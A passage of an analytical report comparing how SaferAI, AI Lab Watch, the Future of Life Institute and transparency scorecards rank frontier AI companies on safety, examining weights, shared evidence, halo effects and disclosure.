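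|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

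Differences in weighting can't explain the disagreement. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven AI Lab Watch categories, so no set of weights would put Meta ahead there. In SaferAI's study, Meta leads in three dimensions and Google DeepMind in one, risk treatment. Even if SaferAI counted only risk treatment, Google DeepMind would lead by 7 points, well short of its 16-point lead on AI Lab Watch.

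Scope explains about a third of that lead. Stein-Perlman gives credit for safety research and planning, which SaferAI's framework-only method mostly leaves out. Google DeepMind's advantage in those two categories accounts for 5.5 of the 16.4 points between it and Meta. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Google DeepMind would still lead Meta by 14.5 to 0.9.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from differences in measurement. The other five categories all have rough counterparts among SaferAI's criteria, but the two raters use different evidence. Risk assessment accounts for 7.6 points of the gap. Stein-Perlman gives Meta 1% in that category because he looks at what the company does to find out whether its models are dangerous, while SaferAI's researchers look at its written commitments, and Meta has put quite a lot in writing. Its framework describes specific threats,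 such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and commits the company to stop development if its safeguards fail.

Stelling and colleagues explain the reversal in much the same way. They say Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modeling (working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe) and more detailed ones on monitoring after release. They say Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

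Their own scores only partly support this. Monitoring belongs to risk treatment, the one dimension in which Google DeepMind leads. They quote a sentence from Google DeepMind as an example of discretionary wording, but that sentence also earns the company 75% on whether it keeps checking that its safeguards work. That is the highest mark of any company, and Meta gets 50%. Meta does score well on looking for entirely new risks after release, where most companies score 10% or less.

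Governance offers a clearer example of the effect of wording. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review the company's decisions. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, which FLI published in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Google DeepMind got 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the score. The councils may still meet as before, so the lower score doesn't show that Google DeepMind's decisions get less scrutiny.

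Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety practice. This is a fair description of Meta and Google DeepMind, since Meta can have the more explicit policy while Google DeepMind does more testing and research. But if the ratings measure different things, neither is evidence for the other's order of these two companies. A reader who wants a single order has to decide whether commitments or actions matter more.

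SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to support a strong conclusion. Meta led in July 2025 as well, but for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists Meta at 33% and Google DeepMind at 17% on risk identification. That difference was worth 4 points overall, while Meta's whole lead was 2 points. Most of the difference came from risk modeling, where Meta had 69% and Google DeepMind 25%. In the later study, Meta has only 41% for risk modeling, and its lead on risk identification is down to one point. It stays ahead overall because of risk analysis and governance.

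Meta's framework doesn't seem to have changed in between. Stelling and colleagues say only xAI and Google DeepMind updated theirs during the work, and that after each update they rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. By then xAI's framework set out five concrete steps by which AI could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta's scenarios may have looked less detailed by comparison. Meta's 28-point drop on risk modeling lowers its overall score by 2.8 points, nearly three times the gap between the two companies.

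### How Google DeepMind lost second place

SaferAI's own ratings also suggest that a rater's choice of evidence may affect the order. Between October 2024 and July 2025, SaferAI narrowed its evidence to safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind apparently fell from second place to fourth, behind OpenAI and Meta.

SaferAI's Siméon Campos told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded that the July reports, including FLI's, "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Both statements fit the idea that the narrower reading lowered the company's score, because research papers no longer earned it points.

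SaferAI changed both scope and measurement, in Berg and colleagues' terms. Some subjects that companies discuss only in papers or system cards dropped out. Others stayed in, but the researchers now scored a company's promise where they could previously consider a completed test.

SaferAI changed which documents its researchers read, but the companies' policies changed too. Chow reported that xAI got zero in 2024 because it had published almost nothing on risk management, and that Campos hoped to raise the grade once it published more. xAI then published a draft framework and scored 18%. Anthropic dropped its commitment on insider threats. With changes like these at several companies, the order could have shifted even if SaferAI had kept reading everything.

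SaferAI also changed its criteria. It added governance as a separate dimension, and Google DeepMind scored only 16% on it in July 2025, against 38% for OpenAI. But this addition doesn't explain Google DeepMind's fall from second place, because without governance the July scores are about 31% for OpenAI, 24% for Meta and 21% for Google DeepMind.

OpenAI also passed Google DeepMind in FLI's index, which assessed more than frameworks. In *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) wrote for FLI that OpenAI had moved up partly by becoming more transparent, posting its whistleblower policy and sharing company information with FLI. The two results are not fully independent, since FLI's report included SaferAI's framework grades. Still, OpenAI's increased disclosure probably explains some of its rise past Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings.

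Scoring everything the companies had published might not have helped Google DeepMind either. The company had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, which Campos called an "egregious failure". That failure concerns system cards, which SaferAI no longer scores. SaferAI could isolate the effect of reading only the frameworks by scoring the same companies twice on the same date, once from their frameworks and once from everything they had published.

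### Changing the weights

Weights explained little of the disagreement among ESG agencies, but they can determine the order of two companies with nearly equal scores. The next table shows the SaferAI study's totals recalculated, first with risk treatment counted twice and then with each dimension left out in turn.

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
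| As published | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Risk treatment counted twice | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 | 13.8 |
| Without risk identification | 37.0 | 33.7 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 14.0 |
| Without risk analysis and evaluation | 38.7 | 35.0 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Without risk treatment | 32.0 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Without risk governance | 29.3 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 16.0 |

Risk treatment covers safeguards such as security for model weights and filters against misuse, so a reader could reasonably want it to count for more than a quarter of the total. If it is counted twice, Google DeepMind's total is (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6 and Meta's is (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0, which reverses their order. Even without a full doubling, Google DeepMind moves ahead once risk treatment counts for more than about 34% of the total. The published dimension scores are whole numbers,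 so a difference of 0.6 is not much larger than the possible rounding error.

Leaving out governance has a bigger effect, because it puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 32.7 to 29.3. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis. Anthropic leads by 3 points on risk treatment and by 14 on governance, and the governance lead puts Anthropic first overall. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, OpenAI would be first. G42 depends on governance even more and would drop from third to fifth without it.

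One SaferAI criterion is whether a body other than the board of directors oversees decisions. Anthropic scores 75% because it consults a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on policy changes, and OpenAI scores zero. At SaferAI's July 2025 weights, this criterion adds 1.9 points to Anthropic's overall score, more than its whole lead. OpenAI gets 1.6 points back on the neighboring criterion because its board has a safety committee and Anthropic's has no dedicated one. Both arrangements are meant to let someone question or overrule management, and it is hard to tell from a framework which does so better.

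The paper also gives OpenAI's governance score as 35% in its tables but 39% in its discussion. The 39% may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. With 39%, the four dimension scores of Anthropic and OpenAI would add up to the same total.

SaferAI didn't rate governance separately in 2024, so leaving it out is a realistic alternative. Anthropic still came first that year, on a broader range of documents. Removing governance from the July 2025 scores leaves the two companies level to within rounding. Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's recent ratings therefore depends on how much someone values its governance commitments.

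The order in AI Lab Watch changes if safety research and planning, which together make up 20% of the weight, are left out. Someone might leave them out because research can help the whole field without showing how carefully a company handles its own models, and because outsiders see little of a company's plans. Without them, OpenAI (15.3) moves ahead of Google DeepMind (14.5), and xAI (3.7) moves ahead of Meta (0.9). Anthropic stays first with 21.4. Removing only one of the two categories leaves Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI.

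There is also a good argument for keeping research in, because published research is work a company has done, and a rater who leaves it out has to rely more on promises. Readers who accept that argument would put Google DeepMind second on AI Lab Watch.

### Which pairs keep their order

Seven pairs of companies had the same order in all three ratings in July 2025. The table shows whether each pair keeps that order when the weights in the SaferAI study and AI Lab Watch change. "Any weights" means that the higher company scores at least as well in every dimension or category, so reweighting could produce a tie but not reverse the order.

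| Order | SaferAI study | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic above OpenAI | Reverses without governance | Holds under any weights |
| Anthropic above Google DeepMind | Holds under any weights | Holds without any two categories |
| Anthropic above Meta | Holds without any one dimension | Holds under any weights |
| Anthropic above xAI | Holds under any weights | Holds under any weights |
| OpenAI above Meta | Holds under any weights | Holds under any weights |
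| OpenAI above xAI | Holds under any weights | Holds under any weights |
| Google DeepMind above xAI | Reverses without risk treatment | Holds without any two categories |

Anthropic and OpenAI stay above Meta and xAI in all of these tests, and Anthropic stays above Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also stays above xAI, except for someone who ignores safeguards altogether. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the rater, as does the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta can rank above or below either Google DeepMind or xAI.

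Anthropic's lead also doesn't depend on any one domain of FLI's index. It leads five of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI leads the other, Risk Assessment, where FLI credits it with a broader set of tests and varied work with outside testers. A company that was more careful would lead in most domains, but so would one that benefited from a halo effect. Reweighting the domains can't distinguish between these explanations, because it takes every score as given.

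It also cannot correct for measurement, the largest cause of disagreement in the ESG study. Meta lost 2.8 points on risk modeling, which suggests how far a SaferAI total can move on a second reading. A change of that size would not erase OpenAI's 12-point lead over Meta, but it would erase a one-point lead.

The frameworks have also changed since SaferAI's researchers scored them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported FLI's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments by July 2026. Anthropic got 50% in the SaferAI study for its commitment to pause when safeguards aren't ready, but that was before its February 2026 policy, in which it removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. Only one point separates Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be safer to treat them as tied on SaferAI's criteria.

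## Tracing what the raters share

Two ratings have a shared source when they use the same evidence, criteria or people. An error in that source can end up in both ratings. The raters themselves disclose several shared sources.

### The documented links

FLI does most of the borrowing. Its index uses SaferAI's criteria for the Safety Frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research for the Existential Safety domain. Both links were in place by July 2025, the best month for comparing all three raters, and have changed somewhat since.

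| FLI edition | Taken from SaferAI | Taken from AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Criteria and a full assessment of each framework | Record of safety research |
| December 2025 | Criteria | Record of safety research, which FLI extended to newer work and more companies |
| July 2026 | Criteria and the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings | Same as in December 2025 |

When FLI's reviewers graded the frameworks in July 2025, they could see SaferAI's marks. FLI attributed the remaining differences between the two sets of grades to the weights its reviewers applied. Since December 2025, FLI has left all the scoring to its own panel, but the reviewers still use SaferAI's headings. In July 2026, their grading sheets had sections called "Identification of Unknown Risks" and "Setting a Risk Tolerance", as SaferAI's study does, and each section summarized what each company's framework says on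 the subject. The sheets have no section for anything SaferAI's scheme leaves out, so a reviewer would have to think of it unprompted.

The link with AI Lab Watch is smaller because research is only one of the four criteria in Existential Safety. Stein-Perlman also stopped updating the site in September 2025, so FLI had to find research published in the following eight months itself for the July 2026 edition.

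The two linked domains make up a third of a company's FLI score. To test whether they produce the agreement, we can remove them from the July 2025 edition and average the other four domains. Anthropic still comes first with 3.18, followed by OpenAI (2.48), Google DeepMind (2.08), xAI (1.41) and Meta (1.13). This order matches FLI's published one, so the rank correlations stay at 0.70 with SaferAI and 0.80 with AI Lab Watch.

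SaferAI and AI Lab Watch borrow almost nothing from each other, but their rank correlation is also 0.70. Stelling and colleagues do cite AI Lab Watch as their source that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version. They use the case to illustrate how little a written commitment may reveal about practice, but the case doesn't affect the scores. Direct borrowing between the raters therefore explains little of their agreement on these five companies.

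The documents the raters share are a bigger concern. All three use safety frameworks, and FLI and AI Lab Watch also use system cards. A system card that exaggerated how thoroughly a company had tested a model could raise the company's score with both, and a framework that promised more than the company delivered could raise it with all three. Removing the linked domains doesn't solve this, since system cards are also the main evidence for FLI's Risk Assessment domain.

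Some of the people behind the SaferAI and FLI ratings have also written a paper together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, including Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's study. Two others have graded companies for FLI, Jessica Newman in both 2025 editions and Robert Trager in July 2026. Writing a paper with 28 other people is a weak tie and no evidence that anyone influenced a grade, but it does suggest that some of the people behind the two ratings think about risk management in similar terms.

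SaferAI has a closer tie to G42. It helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and then ranked it third. SaferAI may have advised G42 to include the items it scores companies on, or its researchers may have scored their own suggestions generously. In either case, we would learn little from the ranking about how G42 handles risk in practice. The tie doesn't affect the agreement between the three raters, because the other two don't cover G42.

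### What sharing does to the odds

To see how much shared sources matter, suppose that a rater comparing two companies puts the safer one first with probability 0.8, and that each company is equally likely to be the safer one before we see any ratings.

If three raters judge independently and each has a 0.8 chance of putting the safer company first, the chance that all three do so is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The chance that all three put the other company first is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. When all three agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 0.512 to 0.008, or 64 to 1.

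If all three ratings repeat the same reading of the evidence, they amount to one judgment. That judgment has a 0.8 probability of being right, so the odds in its favor are 4 to 1 however many raters repeat it.

In practice, we don't know which of these situations we are in. The last row of the table gives each an even chance.

| Situation | All three favor the safer company | All three favor the other company | Odds that they are right |
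|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent readings | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 to 1 |
| One reading repeated three times | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| An even chance of either | 65.6% | 10.4% | about 6 to 1 |

The combined odds are much closer to 4 than to 64 because independent raters rarely all make the same mistake. Of the 10.4% chance that all three are wrong, 10 percentage points come from the case in which they repeat one reading. Even a one-in-ten chance of repetition would lower the odds from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

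Agreement among the raters should also make us suspect more strongly that they are repeating one reading. Independent raters of this accuracy would all agree about 52% of the time, while raters who repeat one reading always agree. Someone who first thought the two situations equally likely should put the probability of repetition at about 66% after seeing one agreement.

It might seem that the amount of agreement could tell us how much the raters share, but many combinations of accuracy and sharing produce the same amount. In July 2025, the three raters agreed on seven of the ten pairs of companies. Suppose that they repeat a single reading on some pairs and judge the rest independently. Each row below would then lead us to expect agreement on 70% of pairs:

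| Accuracy of each reading | Pairs on which all three repeat one reading | Odds that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | None | nearly 500 to 1 |
| 80% | 37.5% | about 8 to 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, each reading is no better than a coin toss, so agreement is no evidence of which company is safer. The model is crude, partly because the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. A rater who puts Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI above Meta must also put Anthropic above Meta. But even with a better model, we couldn't tell the rows apart without knowing which company really is safer for at least some pairs, and that knowledge would have to come from evidence the raters didn't share.

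The actual ratings are probably somewhere between the extremes. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, so they can't both be repeating the same assessment of every company. But all three ratings depend heavily on what companies write about themselves, so 64 to 1 would be far too high.

### Do the criteria favor the first companies to write frameworks?

FLI and SaferAI use the same criteria to rate frameworks, so any bias in those criteria could affect both ratings. If SaferAI based its idea of a good framework on the first ones companies wrote, the criteria might favor those companies.

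METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. The company says risk governance should be "exportable", meaning that others should be able to adopt it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version set out levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. It also committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly.

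Company frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. FLI's July 2026 grading sheets list provisions from the two state laws and the EU's code of practice alongside the evidence on each company. Reviewers who compare companies with those rules are therefore partly using a standard that grew out of the early frameworks.

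SaferAI replies that its criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and finance. It pointed out when it introduced its first ratings in 2024 that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't explicitly refer to the risk management literature. But it also said that its scheme drew on both existing risk management and AI developers' practices, so the criteria aren't wholly independent of what the companies were doing.

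The scores mostly support SaferAI. No company reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions, whereas the leading frameworks would probably do well if SaferAI had modeled its criteria on them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best mark any company received on each criterion would score only 51% overall, and 28% on risk analysis and evaluation.

The early companies also do not lead in every category. Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) score highest for risk modeling, and neither was among the three companies whose frameworks SaferAI discussed in 2024. Every company, including Anthropic, scores below 25% overall for defining risk tolerances and no more than 10% for looking for unknown risks. Google DeepMind, also an early company, ranks fifth of the twelve.

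The suspicion is more plausible for governance. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic's framework is the only one that describes a similar position, and the median score is zero. Anthropic's first policy already included a Responsible Scaling Officer, so the criterion might reward something that Anthropic invented. But banks had chief risk officers long before frontier developers existed, so SaferAI could have arrived at the criterion without reading Anthropic's policy.

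There is stronger evidence that the criteria favor companies with any framework at all. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, and both scored 0.55 in that domain and zero in Existential Safety. If the two linked domains are left out, the companies below the leading three change places:

| Company | All six domains | Without the two linked domains |
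|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 1.33 |

All three Chinese developers now come out ahead of xAI and Meta, while the leading three keep their places. The differences are too small to make a reliable new ranking, but they suggest that the Chinese developers' position relative to xAI and Meta depended on these two domains. It is reasonable to reward a company for publishing a framework, because outsiders can then hold the company to it. It is less clear that a company without one should lose as much when it operates in a country where the state already sets some of the rules.

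### Google DeepMind, Meta and the halo effect

FLI's grades could also reflect a halo effect, because the reviewers know which company they are grading and the same person can grade it in several domains. Two sets of framework grades allow a partial test of this.

| Company | FLI framework grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
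| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |

SaferAI scores Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's. FLI's reviewers graded the two equally in July 2025 and put Google DeepMind 0.83 of a grade point ahead in December. The reviewers therefore didn't just copy SaferAI's order, which eases the concern about shared sources. But the change also brought the framework grades closer to FLI's overall order, as a halo effect would.

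Different weights are one possible explanation. A reviewer in July 2025 put more emphasis on risk treatment and governance because, if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". If SaferAI's study counted only those two dimensions, Google DeepMind would lead Meta, but only by 19% to 17.5%.

But weights can't explain why FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind only 0.10 behind OpenAI in December. In SaferAI's study, Google DeepMind scores closer to Meta than to OpenAI in all four dimensions, so it would remain closer to Meta under any weights. FLI's reviewers must have judged the frameworks themselves differently than SaferAI did.

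They had some good reasons to. Google DeepMind had updated its framework, and the December panel praised it for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment as risks, and for early-warning tests that leave a margin of safety. A reviewer could reasonably value those additions more than SaferAI does and worry less about discretionary wording. The panel also had two new members, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng.

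The reviewers criticized Meta for not defining how it would decide to halt development. They made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, where it was unclear whether any internal body could halt deployment without executives' agreement. This part of the feedback is harder to explain. Perhaps the reviewers thought the rest of Google DeepMind's framework made up for the problem, or perhaps they gave a company they already respected the benefit of the doubt.

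The two companies tied in July, when the reviewers could see SaferAI's marks, and their scores diverged once FLI left the scoring entirely to its panel. Seeing those marks may have limited a halo effect. But Google DeepMind published its new framework in the same period, so the two explanations can't be separated.

Other grades are evidence against a strong halo effect, because reviewers who judged companies only by reputation would be unlikely to give them. In July 2025, the panel gave Google DeepMind 1.0 for Governance and Accountability, below xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. OpenAI got an F for Existential Safety, and Anthropic came second to OpenAI in Current Harms.

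### Anthropic's revised framework

FLI raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B- in July 2026, in the same edition that criticized the company for weakening its promise to pause. GovAI explains that under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause under conditions that depend partly on competitors.

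The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded version 3.2, which allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. A company with such a policy could therefore accept more risk because others were doing so. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve that decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide.

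People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies in effect that this doesn't excuse the change, which "broke promises that many people relied upon" when making important decisions. If a company can withdraw a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, a high rating for making it is weaker evidence of what the company will do.

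One FLI reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". A higher grade alongside such criticism looks like a halo effect, but several explanations that don't involve bias are also possible.

The rise may have been as small as 0.05. Anthropic scored 2.65 in December, a B- starts at 2.7, and FLI's July 2026 report gives only letter grades for the domains. If all seven reviewers graded the domain, one of them raising Anthropic from a C+ to a B- would add about 0.06. The change of reviewers between the two editions could have had the same effect.

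The reviewers also had more to read, including Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and gives 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of large-scale harm. Version 3 also introduced risk reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months, and outside review of them. A reviewer could believe that weakening the pause commitment was a serious mistake and still find the documents as a whole more complete.

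Some of that detail may reflect legal requirements more than greater concern for safety. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws. SaferAI's study doesn't count the compliance framework, because its researchers considered the older policy more comprehensive.

The other companies' grades don't fit a simple halo effect either. If FLI's reviewers were protecting the leading companies, they did it very unevenly. They criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for similar retreats on pausing, but the three companies' framework grades moved differently. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, although it has no great reputation for safety to protect it. OpenAI's stayed at C+. Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C, a drop of at least 0.15, even though FLI listed its latest update as progress.

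Anthropic's Current Harms grade also rose from C+ to B-, by at least 0.27, which is more than one reviewer could cause by changing a grade by a single step. FLI had just added military use to the domain, and Anthropic was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab. They also praised its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance, and this praise may have outweighed the criticism. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because FLI sets no weights within a domain.

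FLI and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic's framework first, but they graded different versions of it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. FLI's grading sheets used version 3.2, although version 3.3 took effect on May 26, eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence. SaferAI's study scored version 2.2, from May 2025. Using different texts makes it less likely that the raters misread the same passage, but neither grade applies to the policy now in force.

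FLI could make a halo effect much easier to detect. It publishes no measure of how much its reviewers agree, and could start by publishing the spread of grades in each domain. It could also ask a second group to grade the frameworks with the company names removed. Experts would recognize some of the texts from their terminology, so the second group would need to be risk managers from other industries who don't follow AI companies closely. If they also graded Google DeepMind's framework well above Meta's, reputation would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

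## Comparing the order with other scorecards of disclosure

All three safety ratings depend on what companies publish, so the raters may simply be ranking companies by how much they disclose. If disclosure alone produced the safety order, scorecards that measure only disclosure should reproduce it. A clear mismatch would count against that explanation, but a match would be harder to interpret because careful companies may also disclose more.

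### How closely the orders match

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria. A company earns a point for each kind of information it makes public, such as the size of its training data or the outside groups that tested its model, regardless of what the information reveals. IBM, for example, earned a point for publishing its model's results on a test of harmful output, and would have earned the same point if the results had been worse.

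IBM came first with 95 points. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. Two people scored every criterion separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

Seven of these companies are also in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71. Random orders would match that well about 4% of the time. Both scorecards rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three, though the Stanford index puts Google ahead of OpenAI.

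The two rankings do not match below the top three. FLI ranked xAI fourth of the seven companies and Stanford ranked it last, and rho for the bottom four is −0.40. But FLI's order for those four also did little to predict their order in its next edition, so the mismatch is weak evidence about disclosure.

The July 2025 ratings are closer in time to the Stanford index, which scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025. For the five companies that all three safety raters cover, the Stanford index gives the same order as AI Lab Watch. Its rho is 0.80 with FLI and 0.70 with SaferAI. Adding it as a fourth rater would raise Kendall's W from 0.82 to 0.84, so this scorecard of disclosure agrees with the safety ratings at least as well as they agree with each other.

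Two scorecards can rank companies in the same order for different reasons. Google DeepMind came second on AI Lab Watch because of its safety research and planning, which the Stanford index doesn't score. It beat OpenAI on the Stanford index because of what it disclosed about topics like training data, releases and researchers' access to its models.

The second scorecard covers eight promises on testing, security and public trust that AI companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. A company could earn a point only through its own public documents and scored zero on any criterion they didn't address, so the scores reflect what companies disclosed, although the title suggests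 a study of what they did.

Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a positive step even if it did something else that undercut that step. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The order of the first four means very little, because only one criterion separates each company from the next. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, which left about seven disagreements per company for the whole team to settle.

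This study covers only four of the companies in FLI's December 2024 edition, for which rho is 0.40. It shares eight companies with SaferAI's study of safety frameworks:

| Company | White House study | SaferAI study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 16% |
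| Cohere | 43.4% | 8% |

Rho is 0.86 for the eight companies and 0.76 without the leading three. This is the best evidence here for the disclosure explanation, because the two studies used different criteria and mostly different documents but ranked the companies similarly.

Company size and type of business could partly explain how the companies rank. The six highest scorers in the White House study all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information on risks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some promises don't suit every company. For example, the promise to protect model weights is a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models.

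The Stanford index and the White House study aren't independent of each other. Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the first edition of the Stanford index, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

### Which disclosures go with a high safety rank

The Stanford index covers many subjects that have little to do with severe risks. The table separates criteria on training data and computing power from those on risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release.

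| Company | All 100 criteria | Data and computing power (26) | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (17) | FLI, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 16 | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 11 | 2.67 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 6 | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 12 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 7 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 4 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1.17 |

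DeepSeek and Meta disclose more about data and computing power than any of the leading three companies. FLI's December 2025 order has a rank correlation (rho) of −0.53 with disclosure about data and computing power, and 0.81 with disclosure about risks, safeguards and monitoring. For the July 2026 order, which adds Mistral, the figures are 0.11 and 0.66. In both editions, companies with a higher safety rank tend to disclose more about risks, but not about how they built their models.

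IBM is 49 points ahead of Anthropic, and 31 of those points come from the 34 criteria on the resources that go into a model, including data, computing power, code and cost. Only 5 come from the 17 criteria on risks, safeguards and monitoring. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it may have fewer valuable secrets to protect than a company training frontier models. In the White House study, IBM came seventh with 53.3%.

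Earlier editions of the Stanford index match the safety order much less closely. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta led in 2023 with 54 points, OpenAI was second with 48 and Anthropic was fourth with 36. In 2024, Meta had 60, Anthropic 51, OpenAI 49 and Google 47.

Meta still came last in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), with an F. Rho between the two 2024 orders is −0.40, based on only these four companies. The mismatch is more striking because FLI used the Stanford index as one of its 42 criteria that year. FLI no longer used it in December 2025.

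Releasing a model's weights can raise a developer's transparency score but lower its safety grade. The Stanford index gives a point for releasing them, but FLI's reviewers criticized Meta for doing so in 2024, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

The two scorecards also diverged over the following year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all lost points on the Stanford index between 2024 and 2025, but all four improved their FLI scores between December 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI fell behind Google on the Stanford index but moved ahead of Google DeepMind on FLI's.

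The opposite trends in the scores may not mean much, because the Stanford team kept only 9 of its 100 criteria unchanged and FLI revised its criteria too. The swap between Google and OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the idea that total disclosure drives FLI's order. The order could still depend on disclosure of the particular things FLI scores. OpenAI rose in FLI's ranking partly because it published its whistleblower policy. Such a policy can earn one point in 100 from Stanford, but two of the four criteria in FLI's governance domain are about whistleblower policies.

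### How the scoring method changes the order

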